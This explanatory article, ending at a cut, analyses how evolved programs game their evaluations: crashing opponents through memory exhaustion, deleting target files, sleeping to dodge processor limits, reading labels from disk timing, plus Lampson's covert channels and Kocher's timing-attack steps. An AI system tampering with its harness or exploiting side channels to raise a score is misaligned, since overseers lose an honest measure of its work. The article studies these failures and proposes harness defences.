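# How evolutionary algorithms exploit computational side effects to game their evaluation

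## Evolutionary algorithms and what a candidate can reach during its evaluation

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a set of possible solutions to a problem, scores each one, and builds the next set by copying the best scorers with changes. Engineers use such algorithms to design lenses, repair faulty software and work out how a robot should walk. The method needs a way to score each solution but no theory of what makes a solution good.

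Each candidate runs on a real computer while other software tests it, and a high score does not always mean it solved the task. Researchers have recorded candidates that scored well because of the memory they used up, the time they appeared to take or the files they deleted.

### The evolutionary loop

Each possible solution is a candidate, and the set of them is the population. The number that the algorithm computes for a candidate is its fitness, or simply its score. The harness is the code and the machine that run a candidate, measure it and compute the score. A simple run goes like this:

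1. The algorithm fills the population with random candidates, say 100 of them.
2. The harness runs each candidate on the task and computes its score.
3. The algorithm selects parents, for example by keeping the 20 best scorers and discarding the other 80.
4. It fills the 80 empty places with altered copies of the parents. Mutation changes a copy at random, and crossover combines parts of two parents.
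5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when some candidate scores high enough or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose one of the 100 candidates happens to get the top score through a flaw in the harness, and its copies keep the trick. The 20 parents have 80 places to fill, so this candidate leaves four copies on average, making five carriers. In the next round, those five leave 20 copies, making 25 carriers. Only 20 candidates can be parents, so after the third round of selection the whole population descends from the candidate that first exploited the flaw.

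Real algorithms are usually noisier than this. Many use tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and makes the highest-scoring one a parent, so mediocre candidates keep some chance. But a tournament depends only on which candidate scored higher, not by how much, so a trick that raises the score slightly beats an otherwise equal rival as surely as a trick that doubles it.

Step 3 uses only the score, so a program that exploits the harness is as likely to be selected as one that solves the task and gets the same score.

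### Evolving code and evolving neural networks

Genetic programming is the form of evolutionary algorithm that evolves computer programs. In its classic version, each program is a small formula stored as a tree. The formula max(x + x, x + 3y) has "max" at the root, two additions below it, and variables and constants at the tips. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. The designer chooses the building blocks, which largely determines what a candidate can do to the machine. A formula made of additions and multiplications takes some time and memory to compute, but it cannot open a file.

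Candidates in program repair can do much more. GenProg, which repairs software by genetic programming, starts from a real program with a bug and evolves changed versions of it. The user supplies a suite of tests, and a version's fitness is the number of tests it passes. These versions are ordinary programs, so they can do things such as write files, allocate memory and wait.

Neuroevolution evolves artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. In the simplest version, a candidate is a list of weights, and mutation slightly changes some of them. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, requires calculating how the error changes with each weight. Neuroevolution requires only each candidate's score, so it is useful when the right output at each moment is unknown, as in a game that ends in a win or a loss.

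Evolution strategies are a family of methods that neuroevolution often uses, and in their modern form they replace outright selection with a weighted average. From the current weights w the algorithm draws N random noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N, scores each of the networks w + σεᵢ, and then updates

w ← w + (α / Nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where Fᵢ is the score of network i, σ sets the size of the noise and α the size of the step. Noise that led to a high score pulls the weights in its direction. Everything a network did during its test enters this update through the one number Fᵢ. The method is in current use on large models: Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with it at the scale of billions of parameters, where most researchers had expected it to fail.

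A neural network only turns numbers into numbers, but it can still cause side effects because other code acts on its output. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, describes a network whose moves in a board game made the opposing programs run out of memory and crash. Enthusiasts value evolutionary search for its unexpected results. In *neuroevolution book* (2025), a post announcing a textbook on the subject, Miikkulainen promises solutions "that often elude human designers". The same search can also find exploits that designers did not anticipate, meaning behaviours that raise the score through a flaw in the harness without solving the task.

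### The intended interface and the actual one

The designer of an evaluation usually has a simple exchange in mind. The harness passes the candidate an input, the candidate returns an answer, and the harness checks it. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and correct answers y₁ to yₙ, the intended score of a program p is

score(p) = the number of tests i for which p(xᵢ) = yᵢ

and nothing else about p should matter.

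The actual exchange is wider. The candidate is a running process on a machine that it shares with the harness, and often with other candidates. It may be able to read more than xᵢ and to change more than its answer. How much more depends on the harness, but these are the usual possibilities:

| What a candidate may be able to read | What a candidate may be able to change |
|---|---|
| The clock, and so how long an operation took | Its run time, real or apparent |
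| The file system, including any file that holds the correct answers | Files, including ones that the harness or other candidates use |
| The order of the tests, if it follows a pattern | Its exit status, the code a program returns to the operating system when it ends |
| Leftover memory, with data from an earlier run | Its memory use |
| Inputs that recur unchanged from one evaluation to the next | Other programs, such as an opponent or the harness itself |

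Anything in the right-hand column is a side effect, meaning something a candidate does to the machine besides returning its answer. A side effect affects the score only if the harness depends on it, and harnesses often do. In one set of program-repair experiments, some tests checked only that the repaired program ended with exit status 0, the conventional code for success, so a program could print the wrong output and still pass.

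A side channel is an unintended path by which information reaches a candidate or by which a candidate influences its score. One kind, the timing channel, carries information in how long an operation takes or, as Shmatikov's lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* put it, in when something happens rather than what happens. Such channels can exist without any bug. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, which deals with computers that hold secrets at several levels of clearance, describes them as typically side effects of trusted software that is working properly. A sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a running program can read, change and consume, can remove many of the entries in the table, but not all of them, because any running program takes time and occupies memory.

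In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a patch is plausible if it passes a given test suite, and correct only if the program then does what it should in all its intended uses. How well passing the tests indicates correctness depends on which behaviours they cover, whether their expected outcomes are valid, and the environment in which they run. Adding tests covers more behaviours, but it does little about a candidate that exploits the environment to pass, since the same exploit may work on every new test.

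### Specification gaming

Exploiting side effects is a form of specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, define this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their first example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead.

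That case arose because the reward measured the wrong thing, not because of a side effect. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case with GenProg. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. This candidate used only the intended interface, taking an input and returning an answer. A test that also checked that all the numbers were still there would have caught it.

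An evaluation rule can be sound on paper and still fail because of a candidate's side effects. For example, "compare each output with the correct output" fails if the candidate can delete the correct outputs. Krakovna and colleagues describe exploits of simulator bugs as failures of abstraction, in which the task description rests on assumptions about the machinery, most of them details the designer never considered. One common assumption is that the system under test cannot affect the specification itself. They accept this assumption for a system in a sandboxed simulator but reject it for one that acts in the real world, where every specification exists physically somewhere, for instance as a reward function on a computer. Program repair falls between the two. A test suite on a researcher's own machine looks like a closed environment, but GenProg's candidates could reach the files that defined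 their targets.

### Three routes to an unearned score

A candidate can change how the harness computes the score. One program evolved by GenProg deleted the target files, and the harness then gave perfect scores to it and other candidates. Crashing an opponent is another example, because the harness records the forfeit as a win.

A candidate can also read the answer instead of working it out. One image classifier reportedly classified images by how long each took to load from disk.

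Finally, a candidate can evade a constraint that the designer meant to impose. When researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

Reading the answer depends on the left-hand column of the table, and the other two routes depend on the right-hand column. The two kinds of route need different remedies. Hiding the answer files keeps candidates from reading them but does not stop a program from sleeping.

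### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers faced the same difficulty decades earlier. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Existing methods could stop the program from opening the customer's other files, but not from sending the data it was processing to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot pass on the data.

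Lampson listed some obvious leaks, such as a program writing the data to a file that its owner collects later, and some odd ones. For example, if the owner gets a copy of the bill for the program's services, the program can encode a few bits in the amount.

A confined program can leak data with only permission to read files. Many systems stop one program from opening a file for writing while another has it open for reading. The confined program opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing, and an error means a one. Two more files, used the same way, serve as clocks that mark when a bit is ready and when it has arrived, so the confined program can send a stream of any length.

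It can also send information by varying how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, while the owner's program measures the changes in the machine's speed. That signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the information through however small the effect, provided it is not zero.

Lampson divided the leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for passing information. The surest way to stop leaks would be to isolate the program totally, so that it calls no other program, but Lampson considered this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative is to trust the operating system to block every channel, which requires listing them all first. He doubted that there would be any rigorous way to do this in a system of even moderate complexity.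 For covert channels, he proposed that the customer specify the program's externally visible behaviour in advance and that the system enforce it, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. He admitted that this could use a lot of computing resources, and suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage, which was to limit how much information a channel can carry.

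In an evolutionary run, the harness is in the position of Lampson's customer and the candidate is the untrusted program. Lampson cared only about data leaking out, but here correct answers can also leak in to the candidate.

His program also has an owner who planned the leak and decodes the leaked data. An evolved candidate can exploit a channel without a plan or an accomplice, because the algorithm tries many variants, the harness scores each one, and a variant that happens to score higher by using a channel leaves more copies.

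Lampson also observed that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in the form of wrong outputs, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Exploits are more like leaks. The score rises just as it would with real progress, so someone has to inspect the candidate to find the exploit.

### Where the recorded cases come from

Many of the best-known exploits reached print through a collection by Lehman and colleagues, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Researchers had shared such stories informally for years but rarely published them, because they usually saw an exploit as a bug to fix before the real experiment could go on. The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists in digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers, and chose from 90 submissions. The article contains 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen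 submission became a co-author.

The people who ran the experiments vouch for the stories, which is better evidence than the hearsay in which many of them had circulated. Some accounts cite an earlier paper on the experiment, but others rest on a participant's memory, in a few cases of events more than 20 years old. The organisers also asked for surprises and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises them most often through a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They are experienced practitioners, but they offer no count to support this judgement.

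## Making the opponent crash: memory exhaustion and forfeited games

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest for their final project. Two players took turns marking cells on a grid with no edges, and the first to mark five in an unbroken line won. Lehman and colleagues describe how one entry won many games by exploiting the lack of edges to crash its opponents.

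### The far-away move

Students could use any method, and most wrote ordinary search programs, which look ahead through possible moves and replies. The exception was a neural network evolved with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution). David Moriarty developed SANE as a doctoral student in Miikkulainen's lab, according to *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter of the textbook Miikkulainen co-wrote.

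SANE evolves a population of single neurons. It assembles them into networks, tests the networks, and scores each neuron by how well its networks did. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen found that SANE learned to balance an inverted pendulum 9 to 16 times faster than an existing learning method. They had also evolved networks that play the board game Othello. In *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, the networks played first against an opponent that moved at random and then against a search program, and arrived at a strategy that people rarely use outside tournaments.

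A network can rate every possible move on Othello's 64 squares, but a grid with no edges would need infinitely many ratings. The contest entry therefore encoded its move as coordinates, using output units with an exponential activation function. Each unit sums its weighted inputs to get z and outputs e^z, so a modest z can give a very large coordinate. The designer wanted a wide range of coordinates, but the encoding also allowed moves thousands of cells from any other mark.

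Networks that opened with a far-away move won many games. The opposing programs kept the board in memory and enlarged it whenever a mark fell outside it. They needed more memory than they could get to include the far-away mark, so they crashed, and under the contest's rules a program that crashed forfeited the match.

Lehman and colleagues call these moves "nonexistent", but a board without edges has a cell at every coordinate, so the network arguably broke no rule. The bug was in the opponents' programs. The behaviour still fits the definition of an exploit because the network won without playing five-in-a-row any better than its opponents.

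### The memory arithmetic

Lehman and colleagues give no board sizes, so these figures are illustrative. If an opponent stores the board as a square array with one byte per cell, a mark at row 8,192 and column 8,192 requires 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 bytes (64 MiB), at least as much memory as a typical desktop computer had in 1997. An exponential unit outputs 8,192 when its input z is about 9.

| Input z to each output unit | Coordinate e^z | Size of the array |
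|---|---|---|
| 6.93 | 1,024 | 1 MiB |
| 9.01 | 8,192 | 64 MiB |
| 10.40 | 32,768 | 1 GiB |
| 11.09 | 65,536 | 4 GiB |

Each increase of 0.69 in z doubles the coordinate and quadruples the size of the array. A linear unit, which outputs z itself, would need an input of 8,192 to reach the same cell, and small random changes to the weights would take far longer to produce an input that large.

Some programs might fit the array to a rectangle around the marks instead of a square. The memory is then e^(z₁) × e^(z₂) = e^(z₁ + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the inputs to the row and column units, so it depends only on their sum. A search program that keeps a separate copy of the board for each move it looks ahead needs several times as much memory. For example, six copies of the 64 MiB array take 384 MiB.

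A program could have avoided this by storing only the occupied cells. Each mark then takes two four-byte coordinates and one byte for the player, so a game with 200 marks fits in 1,800 bytes wherever the marks are. Checking for a win takes 32 lookups, covering the four cells on either side of the newest mark in each of four directions. This program would not have crashed, and it would have gained a free move because its opponent's first mark was too far away to matter.

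Even this program would also need to check that e^z fits in a signed 32-bit integer, which holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. The value passes that limit when z is about 21.5.

Storing the whole grid in an array is a reasonable design. An array is fast to read, and it stays small in normal play because the marks stay close together.

### When the exploit pays

Suppose a fraction q of opponents crash when a candidate plays a far-away move, and honest play wins a fraction w of games. A candidate that uses the exploit and loses to every opponent that survives wins a fraction q of its games, so selection favours the exploit when q exceeds w.

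The assumption is harsh, because one wasted mark does not lose every game. If the candidate beats a share v of the opponents that survive, it wins q + (1 − q)v of its games in all, and the exploit pays when

q > (w − v) / (1 − v)

For example, if a player wins half its games with honest play but only 40 percent when it wastes a mark and the opponent doesn't crash, the exploit raises its win rate when more than one opponent in six crashes.

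The threshold is lowest at the start of a run. Networks with random weights win almost no games against a competent search program, so w is close to zero, and crashing a few opponents is enough to put the exploit ahead of the rest of the population. Selection can then improve the exploit gradually, because opponents run out of memory at different sizes and a mutation that raises z a little may crash one more of them.

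For this to happen, the networks must, while still evolving, have played opponents that crashed. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how that happened. The student may have had classmates' programs to practise against, or may have kept evolving the player between rounds.

The story first appeared in a preprint by Lehman and colleagues in March 2018, about 21 years after the contest. Its co-authors include Miikkulainen, who taught the class, and Moriarty, who invented SANE. But the account is a single paragraph that omits the student's name, the number of entries and the share of games won, and it cites no record of the matches. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* retells the story in one sentence, but Miikkulainen is a co-author of that too, so it isn't independent confirmation. The story is easy to believe because anyone could reproduce the mechanism, but how often the trick worked is unknown.

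### Players that crashed the game itself

Evolved players can also gain by crashing the whole game. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) evolved players for *Rise of Atlantis*, a turn-based strategy game in development at the Technical University of Braunschweig. They wanted automatic playtesters to expose flaws in the rules before people played the game.

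The game ran on a server that held the world and applied the rules, and each player was a separate program. Every turn, the server sent each player a file describing what its units could see, and the player sent back a file of orders. Teams of six or seven undergraduates built three kinds of player. In the simplest, each unit acted on its own drives, such as hunger and fear. The second had "councillors" for subjects such as war and infrastructure, which competed for resources. The third matched situations to responses. In all three, evolved genes set the parameters, for example how strongly hunger affected a unit's choice of action.

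The algorithm selected players by their match results, without computing a score. It began with 128 random players, paired them at random, and deleted the loser of each match until 32 remained. It then refilled the population by crossing randomly chosen survivors, with about one mutated gene per new player, and repeated the matches. Salge and colleagues stopped it after about 24 hours.

Several players evolved ways to crash the game. Salge and colleagues say this was an advantage because players that lost were more likely to be deleted. They don't say how the algorithm recorded a crashed match, but their explanation works only if a crash was better for a player than a defeat. If a crashed match had no loser, a player that crashed every match it was going to lose would always survive the cull, while an average player had a one in four chance (32 in 128).

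They describe one of these crashes in detail. The game stored the number of people in each troop, subtracted one when somebody died, and erased the troop when the number reached zero. Troops came from heroes, special units that could recruit in villages. One evolved player left a hero without food until it was nearly dead, which lowered its efficiency at everything, including recruiting. The game calculated the size of a new troop from the hero's efficiency, so a starving hero could recruit a troop of zero people. When the game subtracted a death from such a troop, the number went to −1, so the game did not erase the troop.

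The resulting "zombie" troops could not die, and they produced food and gold every turn, probably because the game deducted one unit of each per person, so a troop of −1 people added one of each. When a zombie troop entered a battle, the battle simulation crashed the game.

Salge and colleagues thought that ordinary testing was unlikely to have found this bug, because triggering it takes several steps that people instinctively avoid. The simplest players were the best at finding bugs, since they ran faster and could play more games.

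This is better evidence than the story of the 1997 contest, because the researchers published their own experiment at the time, in conference proceedings, with the population sizes and the steps that led to the crash. But zombie troops also brought in food and gold, so selection may have favoured them for the income and not for the crash. Salge and colleagues don't separate the two effects, and they don't report how many matches crashed or how they fixed the bug.

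### Preventing the crash

The simplest way to prevent the 1997 exploit is to use a board with edges, so the harness can reject any move outside it. Montana State University's *Program 4*, a class assignment that also ended in a five-in-a-row tournament, specified a 15 by 15 board. In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen used SANE on small boards, including a 9 by 9 one, where distant moves are impossible.

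The harness also needs to penalize invalid moves. If it only requests another move, a candidate can send invalid ones forever and the match never ends.

Adding edges to the board changes the game, though. To keep the board unbounded, the harness could instead require each new mark to be within ten cells of an existing mark, counting along rows and columns. After 100 marks, none can be more than 1,000 cells from the first in either direction, so an array of 2,001 by 2,001 bytes, about 4 MB, is always large enough.

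But a candidate could abuse this rule too. A mark ten cells out along a row makes 210 new cells legal, while a mark right next to an existing one adds only 21. By scattering its marks, a candidate can give a search program so many moves to consider that it runs out of time rather than memory and forfeits.

Another remedy is to give each player its own memory limit, a standard part of a sandbox. Without separate limits, a candidate can use so much shared memory that its opponent's next request fails, even if the opponent has no bug. Separate limits would not have helped the programs in the 1997 contest, which tried to allocate too much memory themselves. A tight limit would even have made the exploit easier, because a program limited to 16 MiB fails at a board of 4,096 by 4,096, which requires a z of only 8.3.

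Researchers who control the opponents can fix them, for example by making them store only the occupied cells, but the organiser of a student contest can't rewrite the entries.

### Scoring a match that crashed

Some matches will crash anyway, and the harness has to record something. Each of the obvious rules rewards a different behaviour.

| Rule for a crashed match | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| The program that crashed loses | Making the opponent crash |
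| Nobody loses | Crashing any match that is going badly |
| The players start again | Crashing every bad match until a good one comes along |
| Both players lose | Crashing a lost match to lower a strong rival's score |

Replaying crashed matches can give a candidate a large advantage, even though it sounds fair. If a candidate would win 30 percent of its matches and crashes the rest, and the rules allow two replays, it wins at least one of the three attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

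A fairer rule would depend on who caused the crash, which is hard to establish. The operating system reports which program died, but the cause may be elsewhere. In *Rise of Atlantis* the faulty code was on the server, so a crash did not mean that either player's program had failed. The crash could also come long after the zombie troop appeared. If the harness gave the loss to whoever issued the last order, the loser might be an opponent that had just attacked the troop, and the troop's owner could win by waiting for an attack.

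The harness can help locate the fault behind a crash by saving every move and running the match again with a reference player, a program known to be robust, in place of the one that crashed. Given the 1997 opening, a reference player that stores only the occupied cells would keep playing, which would show that the fault was in the opponent's program. If the reference player crashes too, the fault is probably in the harness or the game. The method would suit *Rise of Atlantis* well, because a harness could save the order files and send them to the server again. It fails if the match doesn't unfold the same way twice. For example, a candidate whose moves depend on the clock might crash the original match and behave normally in the second.

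Finding the cause of a crash shows which program was at fault. The opponents in 1997 did have a bug, but the forfeits did not measure how well the network played. The harness can count wins on the board and wins by forfeit separately, so that a candidate with many wins by forfeit stands out.

Dropping crashed matches from the record is riskier. A candidate that would win 40 of 100 matches could raise its win rate to 57 percent by crashing 30 of the 60 it would lose, because the record would then show 40 wins in 70 matches.

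## Reading the answer from timing: images told apart by where they sat on the disk

One evolved image classifier reportedly sorted images by how long each took to load from a hard disk, not by their contents. The loading time depended on the file's position on the disk. The only evidence is a comment on an internet forum.

### From a forum comment to two lists

Adam Ierymenko, a software developer, described the case in 2013 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. His example of a program that earned its score the wrong way fit the theme of the article he was commenting on, a Slate piece by Will Oremus about Microsoft's system for ranking employees. According to MacDailyNews' *Ballmer’s poisonous employee-ranking system helps explain beleaguered Microsoft’s decline* (2013), Oremus argued that the ranking had encouraged people to spend their time on office politics.

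The story then reached two lists of similar cases. Gwern Branwen, who publishes research essays on his website, included it near the end of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, in one line with a link to the comment. He wrote that genetic algorithms for image classification evolved a timing attack that inferred the labels from where the hard drive stored the files. Victoria Krakovna, first author of DeepMind's 2020 article on specification gaming, compiled a longer list, and *Specification Gaming Examples* is a copy of it. Its entry repeats Branwen's line almost word for word and credits him, so the two lists amount to one source.

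Neither entry includes the images, the kind of program that evolved, its accuracy, or how anyone traced the result to the disk. It is also unclear who ran the experiment. Krakovna's list names Ierymenko in its authors column, but that column often lists whoever wrote about a case. For example, it credits Lehman and colleagues for the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents, although a student had entered the player.

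Most other entries in the list lead to a research paper, a company's blog post or a video, and many came from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, but the disk story has no such source.

### The tank story

Branwen's essay is mainly about a more famous story with a similar moral. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it worked perfectly until someone tried it on new pictures. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

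Branwen collected more than 20 versions of the story and found that they disagree about almost everything, including the decade, the number of photographs and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or a difference in film development. None leads back to an original report. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it as a legend, and in a book the same year Hubert told it again without calling it one.

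The tank story probably began with a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk was about research by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford, who published work on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Their paper reports no such failure, and their method appears to have removed differences in overall brightness. But the Army classified the final reports, which made the rumour harder to correct. Branwen concludes that people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until they took it as fact.

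The disk story is better sourced than this in one respect, because it can be traced to a named person and a date. But it could still have started the same way. If a classifier had scored suspiciously well, and somebody had guessed that it was timing the disk but nobody had checked, the one-line summary would be identical.

Branwen also quotes a first-hand case from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose team built a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held one class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that varied by day, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles. The team discovered this from a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer.

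If the students saved the pictures as they went, the files of each class probably also ended up next to one another on the disk, as the timing explanation requires. A saliency map would be less help in that case, because the answer wouldn't depend on any part of the image.

### How a file's position affects its loading time

A hard disk stores data in circular tracks on spinning platters, with each track divided into sectors. To read a file, the drive moves its head to the right track (a seek), lets the head settle, and waits for the right sector to rotate under it. At 7,200 turns a minute, one turn takes 8.33 milliseconds (ms), so the wait for the sector averages half that, about 4.2 ms.

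In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Hard Disk Drive Access Time Models* (2014), Crume, Maltzahn and colleagues tested how well a program can predict these times. They recorded 32,000 random reads in a small region at the start of a 500 GB drive and trained neural networks to predict each read's time from the positions of the sector just read and the next one. Always predicting the average time gave a mean error of 1.65 ms, while a tuned network reduced it to 0.16 ms. Within that region, then, read times depend mostly on position rather than chance.

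But the researchers first had to find the rotational patterns and feed them to the networks as extra inputs. Without these inputs, the networks barely beat the average. An evolved classifier is unlikely to learn such fine structure. Long seeks are much easier to predict, because a simple smooth function of the two positions closely approximates their duration. If one class is far away on the disk, a single comparison is enough, because a slow image belongs to that class.

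Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and somebody copied a folder of cat images and then a folder of dog images to an empty disk. The drive will usually store them in that order. On the drive Crume and colleagues used, an early track holds about 1.3 MB, or 13 images of 100 KB, so 1,000 cat images fill about 77 tracks and the dog images come next.

Access time depends mostly on how far the disk head moves from the previous sector to the next one, rather than on the image's class. If the harness loads cats and dogs in random order, the move is short when an image follows one of its own class and long when it follows one of the other, so on average the two classes take equally long.

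A candidate that stored its last answer could still exploit this by repeating the answer after a short move and switching after a long one. One mistake would make every later answer wrong until the next mistake.

If the disk head starts from the same place each time, the load time directly shows an image's class. The head could do so if the harness saved each result to a log file beside the cat images before loading the next image. Wherever the head starts, large files can also load faster from the outer tracks, which hold more sectors than the inner ones.

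A file's position in its directory may also affect timing, because the operating system has to find the file's name before it can open the file. *Timing attacks against file systems*, by the security company Wallarm, distinguishes file systems that search a directory as a plain list from those that use faster structures such as trees. In a list, later names take longer to find, so if the cat images came first, the dog images would take slightly longer to open even if the disk head never moved.

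### The candidate needs a clock

The candidate must also have some way to measure time. A classic genetic programming formula can't, because it only combines pixel values by arithmetic. A candidate that is a full program might load the image itself and read the clock before and after.

A harness can also accidentally make a candidate's answer depend on loading time, even if the candidate never reads a clock. Suppose the harness allows 50 ms per image, starts counting when loading begins, and takes whatever answer the candidate has when time runs out. A candidate that starts with "cat" and changes to "dog" after a certain number of steps will answer "dog" only for images that load quickly, because only those leave it enough time to make the change.

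This makes it harder to believe that the program used timing than that the images were stored in different places on the disk. The natural way to test a classifier is to load the image before starting the candidate program, which then cannot time the loading. Whether the story is plausible therefore depends heavily on what kind of program evolved, and neither list includes that.

### How often a time threshold is right

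Suppose cat images take m milliseconds to load on average and dog images take m + D. Both times vary randomly, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, and half the images are dogs. The best rule is to answer "dog" when the time is above the midpoint, m + D/2, because times above it are more likely to come from dogs than cats.

The rule misjudges a cat when the noise adds more than D/2, which is D/2s standard deviations. It misjudges a dog equally often, by symmetry, so

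P(correct) = Φ(D / 2s)

where Φ(x), the normal cumulative distribution, is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Averaging n independent reads divides the noise by √n, which gives

P(correct) = Φ(√n · D / 2s)

| Difference in means, D | One read | Average of 4 reads | Average of 16 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 s | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| s | 69% | 84% | 98% |
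| 2 s | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

In the region that Crume and colleagues measured, the standard deviation of read times, s, was about 2 ms. If the two classes are close together on the disk and their average read times differ by 0.5 ms, a single read identifies the class correctly 55 percent of the time. If the head always starts beside the cat images, and reaching the dog images adds 5 ms, accuracy rises to 89 percent.

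The first of these signals is probably too weak to be reliably selected for. On 200 images, a classifier that is right 55 percent of the time gets about 110 right. Random guessing gets 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7, and the luckiest of 100 random guessers typically gets about 118. A classifier that is right 89 percent of the time gets about 180, far more than luck can explain.

The formula is approximate because it assumes bell-shaped noise. If the head arrives at a random moment, every wait for the right sector from zero to 8.33 ms is equally likely. With noise of that shape and D equal to s, one read gives the right answer 64 percent of the time, rather than the 69 percent predicted by the formula.

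### Reading the same file again

Reading each file 16 times, as the table suggests, doesn't help a candidate with a weak signal, because the operating system keeps recently read files in a cache in memory. Only the first read comes from the disk. The other 15 come from memory and take almost no time, wherever the file is on the disk.

So the average of the 16 times is roughly the first time divided by 16. This shrinks both the timing difference between cats and dogs, to D/16, and the noise, to s/16. Their ratio is unchanged, so the accuracy is the same as after one read. With D equal to a quarter of s, that is 55 percent, while 16 independent reads would give 69 percent.

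Avoiding the operating system's cache wouldn't be enough, since the drive has its own. The drive in the 2014 experiments had a 32 MB cache, enough for about 320 images of 100 KB. Even without any cache, a second read right after the first gives the candidate little information. The head is already on the right track and has just passed the file, so the drive has to wait for nearly a full turn, which takes the same time for cat and dog images. To get a fresh measurement, the candidate would have to move the head elsewhere between reads.

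### Caches, solid-state drives and preloading

Caching also makes the whole story less plausible. If a population of 100 candidates reads every image in each generation, the first candidate gets the images from the disk and the other 99 get them from memory, where disk position no longer matters. Crume and colleagues ran their drive from a computer with 12 GB of memory, which would hold about 120,000 images of 100 KB. The exploit therefore needs a set of images too large for memory, or a harness that reads from the disk every time.

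Crume and colleagues avoided this problem by reading random single sectors, which kept caching and read-ahead to a minimum. Read-ahead fetches the data that follows a request before anyone asks for it, so a neighbouring file may load almost instantly. An evolutionary harness usually reads whole files instead, often in the same order each time, and any pattern in that order also leaks information.

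Caching can also strengthen a timing signal. Wallarm notes that it reduces requests to the storage device, which removes noise from the measurements. If the cat images were in memory because someone had just looked through their folder, they would load far faster than the dog images, with almost no overlap in load times. But the first candidate to load the dog images would put them in memory too, unless something then cleared them out.

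A solid-state drive has no moving parts, so a file's position has little effect on its loading time, which removes most of this timing signal. File size still affects loading time. A drive that reads 500 MB per second needs 0.2 ms for a 100 KB image and 0.4 ms for a 200 KB one, and compressed photographs of detailed scenes tend to be larger. A candidate could therefore use loading time to estimate size on any kind of drive, although size, unlike disk position, is a property of the image.

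A harness that loads every image into memory before it starts the candidates removes the disk from the measurement altogether.

### Timing attacks that people design

For decades, people have deliberately used timing channels to steal secrets. In 1996, cryptographer Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover a secret key by measuring how long a device takes to use it.

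In these systems, the device raises a number to a secret power and works through the bits of the key one by one. For each bit that is 1 it does an extra multiplication, and how long that takes depends on the number. An attacker who knows the numbers can proceed as follows:

1. Time the device on many different numbers.
2. Guess that the next bit is 1, and calculate how long the extra multiplication would take for each number.
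3. Subtract these predictions from the measured times.
4. See whether the remaining times vary less than before. If they do, the guess was right, because the subtraction removed a real source of variation. If the bit is 0, the subtraction adds unrelated variation, and the times vary more.
5. Go on to the next bit.

As with the disk, more measurements make the answer more reliable. *Time Trial* (2014) reports experiments on how small a time difference an attacker can detect over a network. Timing attacks also work against automated tests. *Hacking a ProgComp with Side Channels* describes a programming contest that hid its test inputs, blocked network calls and made the file system read-only, but published each program's execution time, which a contestant could use to recover information about the hidden inputs.

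In all these attacks, a person works out where the leak might be and can tolerate many steps without reward. An attacker who has recovered ten bits of a long key still can't read anything. An evolutionary algorithm selects on the current score, so a timing exploit has to raise that score almost immediately. The rule "slow means dog" does this because the first candidate to follow it gets more answers right. A method like Kocher's would be much harder to evolve, unless the score rose with each recovered bit.

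### Tests that would settle the case

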